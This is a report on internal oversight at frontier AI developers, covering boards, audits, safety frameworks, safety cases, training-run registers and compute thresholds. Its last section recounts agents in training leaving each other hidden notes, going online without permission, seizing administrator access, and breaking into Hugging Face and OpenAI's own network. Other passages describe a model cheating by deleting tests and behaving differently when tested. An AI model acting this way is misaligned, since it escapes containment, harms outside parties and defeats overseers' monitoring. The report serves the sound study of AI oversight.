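| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors | The Foundation's board | Briefings on major releases; company board papers, through its chair | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One employee | Not specified in the policy | Full risk reports and internal criticism | Approves, together with the chief executive |
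| Anthropic: board | Directors | The Trust elects a majority | Approved risk reports and the criticism of them | Approves only if the case relies on competitors' risks |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees without a financial interest | Existing trustees | Approved risk reports, the criticism of them, and regular briefings | Approves only if the case relies on competitors' risks |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Executives and senior staff | The company | Response plans and project reviews | Approve response plans |

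### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The operating teams do the work and control its everyday risks. A risk function sets standards and challenges the operating teams. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that executives can't easily suppress the findings.

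At an AI developer, the engineers running a reinforcement learning job would be responsible for its sandbox. A safety team would decide how strong the sandbox had to be and test it. An auditor would check that the test happened, that the right person approved the result, and that nobody quietly changed the settings afterwards. Auditors don't usually stop work themselves, but they can discover that somebody else's formal power to stop it has no effect in practice. For example, an auditor at Utah State University could have noticed that the university had listed dozens of projects as approved before its biosafety committee had ever met.

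The "three lines of defence" model has a mixed record. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge people who were making money. AI companies could easily have the same problem, since the researchers who build the best models are expensive, famous and hard to replace.

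An AI developer can also dissolve its risk team in a reorganisation. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in August. The team had tested whether the company's models could help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. OpenAI moved this work into other groups five months after recruiting the team's leader from Anthropic. Testers may learn more by working alongside the people who build the models, but sharing a manager and a deadline with those people may make it harder to report bad news.

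Internal audit is the least developed of the three. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, although developers paid outsiders to test particular models and obtained security certificates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make somebody responsible for such checks and to report the results to the board, but lets them decide how.

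Gomez and colleagues propose a chief audit executive who draws up a plan for the board to approve. The auditors could examine any of the following:

- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards resist attack. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can hold up a launch, and goes out of date quickly as new jailbreaks appear.
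- **The systems around it:** whether access controls, logs and alarms work in practice. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills, and these systems change more slowly than models do.
- **The governance:** whether committees meet, warnings reach the right people, and anyone can override a gate. This is the cheapest kind of audit and stays valid longest, but a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

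Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year could release three models between audits. Continuous audits would catch more but take up the time of safety staff who are already busy.

Independence is also hard to combine with secrecy. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but the company controls their careers. An outside firm is more independent and may be more trusted, but giving it access to model parameters or training methods gives thieves another way to reach them. Gomez and colleagues favour putting an employee in charge and bringing in outside specialists for particular jobs. Auditors could work in a secure room, or have access to certain files for a limited period.

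Most companies could start with audits of governance and security controls, which require little new science. They would also need to audit the models, because checking meeting minutes won't reveal a badly designed biology test.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, 780 scores in all. For each score, it quotes the relevant passages, explains the reasoning and suggests improvements.

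Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
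| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance. Low scores there are harder to excuse because any company can appoint a risk officer or write down who has a veto, whereas nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Three others mentioned a similar role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for internal audit. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, without specifying who made the final decision.

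Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so their scores don't show how companies behave. A company with strong private procedures would score badly if its public policy was vague, and a company would score well for commitments it never carried out. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria come from an earlier framework by SaferAI, the organisation where they did the research, so a company that managed risk in a different but effective way might lose marks. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their policies.

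### Getting around the Deployment Safety Board

Well before it published a framework, OpenAI ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft that was supposed to review and approve powerful new models before release. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied it. After the article appeared, it confirmed that it had run small tests with an early OpenAI model before the board had reviewed it, though approval came later.

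Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, which *The Wall Street Journal* excerpted in 2025, describes two other episodes. In late 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Later, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

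Microsoft's confirmation makes the India case fairly solid. The other two depend on people who later fell out with Altman, and an honest misunderstanding could explain either of them. In all three cases, though, the safety board could refuse a model submitted to it but apparently had no way to prevent a launch it hadn't been told about. A technical gate would have helped, such as a system that won't serve a model to users without a recorded approval. Toner and Murati each discovered the problem by asking for evidence when they could have been expected to take what they were told on trust.

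### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, using the board's strongest power. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public almost no details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

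The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review for the new board concluded that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Toner has since alleged that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety, because the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

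The employees had several reasons to support Altman. Many admired him, the board hadn't explained its decision, and a planned share sale that would have made some of them rich was at risk. Whatever their motives, they showed that directors can't easily remove a chief executive if the staff are willing to follow him to a competitor.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a committee could hold up a single model. Delaying a release for a month threatens fewer people's jobs and savings than removing the chief executive does, and the committee would probably have test results to justify it. In that respect, the power the attorneys general secured in 2025 may be easier to use than the much larger power the directors had in 2023.

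### Three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

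OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

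The researchers gave their version in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press about models that would be harder to monitor, and they deny dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. Each also described a more specific dispute:

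- Korbak wrote on social media that the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.
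- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter maintains that senior people supported this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves, but OpenAI could contradict their specific claims if they were false. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish without exposing private information. The main factual disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was writing the relevant ones during the investigation. OpenAI could largely settle this, without discussing anyone's conduct, by publishing its rules for contact with outside assessors and the dates they took effect.

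The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified. Someone who now has to brief METR may withhold a useful document because they aren't sure they're allowed to share it. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is reasonable whichever account is right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

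OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, alleged that it had officially warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied that his warnings to the board had led to his dismissal. If it did warn him for sending the memo, that was a serious mistake, because a board that can't hear directly from staff has to rely on the executives it is supposed to oversee.

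Professional standards for internal auditors call for the board to approve the appointment and removal of the head of audit, which gives that person some protection from executives. An AI developer could extend that protection to the head of its risk function and to employees who act as contacts for an outside investigation. Executives could still suspend someone's access immediately if they suspected a leak, but a board committee would see the evidence before any dismissal became final.

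### Reporting a broken rule

Anthropic employees who think the company is breaking its safety policy can report it anonymously or by name. They have more than one possible recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board quarterly on reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If it confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

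In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. This should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse a colleague. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for general safety concerns. But the formal process covers violations of the policy, and the February 2026 rewrite turned several of the company's promises into goals or recommendations. Employees therefore have fewer firm rules to hold the company to.

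OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That October it published a policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and preserves employees' right to go to the authorities. The policy covers misconduct in general, while Anthropic's process is more specific about who receives a complaint about a broken safety commitment and when the board must be told.

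Both companies previously used agreements that could keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises. Its policy now prohibits any such promise that would stop someone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the promise exists.

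A reporting channel is hard to judge from its rules, and a year without complaints could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to use it. Anthropic has published some evidence about minor lapses, such as the finding in its review of the first year under its policy that it had completed one set of tests three days late. It has also promised to commission an outside check of its procedures roughly once a year. But its policy doesn't require it to publish how many reports staff make or what happens to them. A yearly count of reports, including how many were substantiated and how many of the reporters had since left the company, would let outsiders see whether staff trust the channel and would reveal little that a competitor could use.

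## Can a training run be reviewed and registered before it starts?

The committees and officers at AI developers mostly judge models that already exist. By then the company has paid for the training, and the model may have been acting on real computers for weeks. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Reviewers who assess a run before training starts have to judge the plan and its precautions instead.

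### The safety case for a run

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, set out how a training run could be reviewed. They cover frontier reinforcement learning runs that are about to start or already under way. According to 卜, the safety case must address alignment training, containment and monitoring.

On alignment, the training team has to show that the run is unlikely to teach the model bad habits. Suppose a task rewards Larch, the imaginary model, for making a program pass its tests, and the grader fails to detect when Larch deletes the tests. Larch gets full marks for cheating, so training makes cheating more common. OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the data, and AI agents to find and repair flawed tasks. The team should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently, which would make good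 results less reassuring.

Containment means protecting both the sandbox and the research systems that host it with several layers of security, while testers continually look for a way through. The company must also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did during training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

The monitoring has to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, which usually means accepting many false alarms. Suppose a million task attempts include 20 serious violations. A monitor that catches 19 of them and wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 50 for each real one. Staff could easily fall behind, so OpenAI wants the affected run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by a set deadline.

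This is a good default, but a tired engineer could acknowledge an alert without resolving it, just to keep an expensive run going. OpenAI's rule for critical security boundaries is stricter, since the on-call team is expected to pause the activity unless it can establish that the alarm is false. The same rule would make sense for the most serious alerts during training.

### Dissent reports and vetoes

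Once the safety case is ready, another team member writes a dissent report. This person looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to the panel of senior leaders, which includes a head or vice-president of research. Any member of the panel can veto the run.

The people who write a safety case usually want to start the run, so they have little reason to look for flaws in the case. A dissenter has a reason to look, and can point out safeguards that could all fail together, like emergency generators kept in one basement. But a dissenter who has the same manager as the training team may be reluctant to press the point. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's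 safety case programme. The letter can't establish how widespread the fear was, but dissent reports would be among the first things it would weaken. OpenAI could give the dissenter some protection by letting the board's safety committee choose who writes the report.

Giving several people a veto helps most when they judge the run separately. If three reviewers each had a half chance of spotting a serious flaw, and their judgments were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But reviewers read the same documents and probably discuss them, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A veto can also affect who gets the job, because a company may prefer a more relaxed head of safety if that person can stop its most valuable project. A sharp adviser who has no veto could be more useful than a complacent executive who can block the run.

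OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants both to count in their performance reviews. This should make them take safety seriously from the start, but it also gives them a reason to play down incidents. Reviews could reduce that temptation by rewarding leaders who report problems promptly, even embarrassing ones.

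Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. The committee would then depend less on executives' briefings. But being able to read a safety case doesn't give the committee the power to stop a training run, and its power to halt releases may not extend to training.

A safety case can also become invalid partway through a run, for example when someone discovers a flaw in the sandbox software. OpenAI wants a plan ready for immediately pausing every affected run.

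OpenAI published these guidelines as recommendations, and had introduced some related controls separately:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety documents, dissent reports, vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pauses for unanswered alerts | OpenAI was implementing the recommendations in late September and expected to revise them |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An aim |
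| A framework that turns the guidelines into fixed rules | OpenAI was still working on it in September |
| Alignment tests before wider internal use | Mandatory for Astra by 9 September |
| Training without internet access, with an automatic stop | Part of the company's November account of its safeguards |
| Control Room | Covered all frontier research by 10 November; OpenAI was extending it to other research |

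### The gate before internal use

The stages in OpenAI's November account put the tightest restrictions on the least tested models. During research, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment loosens some of these restrictions because a model that helps engineers needs access to the company's code and tools, so the company needs a gate between the two stages.

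Lehane described a gate for Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold. Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment", and OpenAI monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. The word "broader" suggests that a smaller group could use the model before the evaluation. That may be sensible, since limited use had already revealed behaviour that OpenAI's earlier tests missed, but monitoring then has to work before the gate as well as after it.

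Anthropic has a comparable step. Its risk report of August 2026 describes a review that takes place before the company deploys a model internally.

Some evidence suggests that companies need to be held to this. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Their claim is about the industry in general and doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of Astra. But a company could show whether safeguards were in place for a particular model by recording when the first employee gained access, when each safeguard began working and who approved the change.

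### What a register entry would contain

Those dates belong in a register, along with the facts a reviewer needs before a run. The table gives a possible entry for Larch's reinforcement learning, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named research director and a deputy | Somebody has to answer an alarm at night |
| Purpose | Better performance on coding tasks that take several days | Reviewers can tell if the work has changed |
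| Starting point | The final checkpoint from pretraining | Investigators can find other models with the same flaw |
| Compute | 4 × 10²⁵ operations, after 7.2 × 10²⁵ in pretraining | A sudden increase is easy to detect |
| Data | Two million coding tasks, graded by an older model | A reviewer can ask who checked the grader |
| Expected abilities | Probably High in cybersecurity, with a 5% chance of Critical | The company can prepare safeguards in advance |
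| Stop conditions | Contact with the internet, or a test score above the forecast range | Staff don't have to negotiate during an emergency |
| Later uses | Internal coding, and grading the next model's work | The company can trace the damage if Larch turns out to be misaligned |

The forecast is most useful if the team can't change it afterwards. If Larch reaches Critical after its owner put the chance at 5%, reviewers should pay more attention to the tests than to the next forecast. After a few dozen runs, they would know whether outcomes the company gives a 5% chance happen about one time in 20 or much more often.

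Companies could easily neglect the last field, because a model's influence continues after they stop using it. Suppose Larch gives high marks to work that hides errors, and the company uses those marks to train a second model. Withdrawing Larch wouldn't repair the second model. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI's guidelines call for an easy way to identify everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating data or grading, so that the company can undo the effects.

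A run's purpose also matters when the company has to decide which jobs can continue. When OpenAI paused many Astra jobs in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first. To do that, it had to know which jobs those were.

OpenAI's Control Room already tracks running jobs, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how it stops them. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that would generate it checks the job's permission and refuses. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to make it immediate. If Control Room fails,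 or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

The same mechanism could enforce registration. The software would reject any job without a complete register entry, and higher-tier work would also need a recorded approval. This would prevent a job from skipping review because someone forgot to tell the reviewers, as apparently happened with OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. But Control Room works by withholding a model's output, and pretraining on existing text doesn't use model output. To control pretraining, the company would have to put the check in the system that allocates computer chips.

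### Counting operations

A register needs a rule for which runs to include, and governments have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations in training. For a standard language model, engineers estimate this as:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

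Suppose Larch has 400 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than seven times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but below the 10²⁶ that the United States once used. A cluster that sustained 10¹⁹ operations per second would need about 83 days for the run and would pass the EU threshold on the twelfth day.

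The reinforcement learning in Larch's register entry adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.12 × 10²⁶. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore cover Larch only if it counted both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Even a law that counts reinforcement learning has to specify which operations count. Larch generates many attempts at each task, and the training process uses them to adjust the parameters. If generating the attempts takes three-quarters of the operations, and the law counts only the adjustments, the total falls to 8.2 × 10²⁵ and Larch is below 10²⁶ again.

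Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should then include only those. If Larch used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, pretraining would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

Companies can also shift computation from one model to another. If a large model generates a smaller one's training data, the smaller one benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by counting synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts later reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

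OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the Californian or European definition, so its coverage depends partly on calculations of training compute. It covers these models after external deployment, and in some cases during internal use, but then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company's Preparedness Framework instead uses a model's abilities, which are more directly related to the danger but harder to know before a training run.

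### Telling the government, or asking it

The American rule came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models they were training or planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports, including on runs planned for the next six months. It had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

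The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the second condition often applies first. Larch's developer would know from the calculation above, before pretraining began, that the model would cross the threshold. If it waited until Larch passed 10²⁵ on day 12, it might not notify the Commission until day 26, almost a third of the way through the run. The notice isn't a request for permission, though the company may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size.

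Specialists supported advance registration well before the recent incidents. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and non-profits about 50 practices, including registering large training runs with a government body in advance. Registration scored about 0.9 or higher on a scale from −2 to 2, because it wasn't among the five practices with the lowest average support. No more than about 13% of respondents disagreed with it, because it wasn't among the five with the most opposition. Telling a government before deployment was among the five with the lowest support, with an average of 0.9.

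The researchers chose experts in the safety and governance of very capable AI, so respondents were probably more worried about it than most AI researchers. The idea was also easy to support in 2023, when nobody had to agree on how to count operations or who could read the register.

An internal register, notice to a government and prior approval each solve a different problem:

| | Internal register | Notice to a government | Prior approval |
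|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the run | People inside the company | The company and officials | The company and officials |
| Can it start without outside consent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main advantage | Detailed and always up to date | The company can't keep the run's existence secret | Someone outside the company can stop it |
| Main weakness | The company can ignore it | Officials may learn too little, or have no power to act | Delay, and pressure to approve |

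An internal register can contain the exact sandbox settings and the name of the engineer on call. A government needs less detail, and a central file of every developer's training methods would be very attractive to spies. Officials could work out which company to question from a short notice listing the run's owner, planned compute, forecast and security level. Inspectors could read the rest on the company's premises.

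Some proposals go further and would require approval. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and the company in November 2026, proposes shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify what the first threshold is or how a company would pass the check.

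OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is more informative than compute because it reflects what the model has learned. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity could miss gains made in the stage of training that OpenAI's September guidelines were written for.

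*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would give the main decisions to the government. Federal agencies would define hazard levels within six months and attach safeguards to each, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. The UK is more cautious. AISI wants to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements.

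Approval could also be slow. The new national body for high-risk biology normally has 90 days for a review, which is longer than Larch's whole pretraining run. If each run had to wait that long, companies would have a reason to combine several experiments into one large application, which would be harder for reviewers to understand. A regulator could avoid some of this by approving a developer's security and containment in advance for a class of runs, then requiring separate approval only for plans that depart from them.

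### Forecasts can be wrong

Reviewing a training run before it starts depends on forecasts, some of which are surprisingly good. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. An accurate forecast of average performance therefore isn't enough to plan for a weapons threshold, which depends on particular abilities.

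This is a good argument against a single approval for the whole run, but a weaker one against reviewing the plan, because many precautions don't depend on the forecast. Reviewers can check before the run whether the sandbox has an internet connection, whether the logs are secure and who will answer an alarm. They can wait until the checkpoints to judge dangerous abilities.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* recounts that the framework's first version planned evaluations whenever effective compute doubled during a run. If OpenAI tested Larch at 0.9, 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the last two tests would be nearly six weeks apart, and half the training would happen between them. Adding weekly tests would close that gap, and a score outside the forecast range could trigger an immediate review.

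### Runs don't stay in one piece

A training run often consists of several stretches of training, because engineers restart it after a hardware failure or go back to an earlier checkpoint when the model has begun to learn badly. They also make branches, in which several teams train the same checkpoint for different purposes. If five teams each added 10²⁵ operations to Larch's pretraining, each branch would total 8.2 × 10²⁵. The whole project would have used 1.22 × 10²⁶, but no single model would reach the American threshold.

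A company could split a training run into parts to avoid a rule. More often, a team would just be annoyed at having to file a new form after every machine crash. The register can deal with both if each entry names the checkpoint its run started from. Restarting the same plan would need only a note, while changing the data, the tools or the goal would need a new entry and possibly a new approval. Developers may resist even this, since 13.7% of respondents in Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed with treating updates much like new models, one of the highest levels of opposition to any practice.

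### Small runs can be dangerous

Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written for. A small model trained on virus sequences might be more worrying than a huge one trained on customer service calls. A modest amount of reinforcement learning could also make an existing model much better at breaking into computers.

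Unlike a model's abilities, compute is something a company can estimate before a training run and an auditor can check against chip use and electricity bills. It is a reasonable basis for deciding who has to file a form, but a poor measure of safety. The register should also include smaller runs that involve hazardous biology, hacking, or models with unusual access to company systems. Governments can lower the compute threshold as methods improve, though this would also bring in more models that are harmless.

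### Could anyone judge the safety case?

Registers and thresholds can bring a training run to reviewers' attention, but the reviewers still have to decide whether its safety case is good enough. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they want to show is safe. If the boundary is too small, they overlook risks they are responsible for. For a training run, a boundary around the model and its sandbox would leave out the shared servers from which the sandbox downloads software. Engineers also usually argue that a system is safe in specified conditions and when used as intended. A model that looks for ways around its controls could leave those conditions, and it may behave differently once it recognises a test.

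Westover (2026) is more critical in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He thinks nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and their approval could make dangerous work look respectable. He also worries about favouritism between companies, and about pauses that last too long and let an adversary catch up.

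Westover mainly criticises a system that blocks dangerous deployments. He compares this to waiting until a car is near a cliff before braking, and points out that thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never deployed the resulting model. A gate before training answers part of this objection because it applies earlier and can include security against theft, but it strengthens the rest because reviewers have even less evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

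Safety cases are still worth writing, even if no one can prove that the model is safe. A team that has to explain its containment may find a missing firewall rule, and a dissenter may find it if the team doesn't. But neither regulators nor a company's own executives should treat a well-written safety case as strong evidence that a very capable model can't cause a catastrophe.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers limits that don't depend on such judgments. One would cap how much computing a company may use for AI research, perhaps at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Another would bar companies from using any model for AI research until six months after they made it. Both would slow safe projects along with dangerous ones, and companies would argue about what counts as AI research. But an inspector could enforce the six-month rule with little more than two fields in the register, the date training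 ended and the list of later uses, if the company filled them in honestly.

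## What happened when internal oversight was tested in 2026?

OpenAI wrote its guidelines for training runs after its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Over the following months it slowed some of its training and shelved a release. Anthropic searched its records, found similar incidents, and later delayed a model. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether oversight inside a developer works, although most of it comes from the two companies.

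### Eight weeks of warnings

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it never planned to release. The models worked as agents on long tasks inside sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal server. They discovered that they could also use the server to leave each other notes, and later to get online. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe what happened next.

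| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently didn't notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the notes and going online without permission |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
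| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Investigated a second alert, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 13–18 July | Began attacking OpenAI's own network | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a research computing cluster | Investigated a third alert, stopped the tests, and realised that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

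OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first sighting to find the link with Hugging Face. The information was available much earlier, but it repeatedly didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI hasn't said whom the team told in May. In June the responders worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server's failure didn't know about the message board. The CDC's leaders were similarly late to hear about the contaminated influenza virus in 2014.

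The decision on 27 June is harder to explain as a failure of communication. The monitoring tool had raised an alert and the responders had found the cause, yet they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the responders may have thought a hacking test was bound to set off security alerts. This alert was real, so OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the test if the system had graded the alert as severe.

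In July the responders treated the problem mainly as a server flaw. They sensibly closed the routes they knew about and removed the stolen access, but the models hadn't changed. Within about a day of the restart, agents were online again by a different route.

The delay may also have made the models worse. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and that they did this increasingly during the run. The model that did most of the damage came partly from that run. If someone had stopped the training in May, OpenAI could have repaired the tasks before they reinforced the behavior so much.

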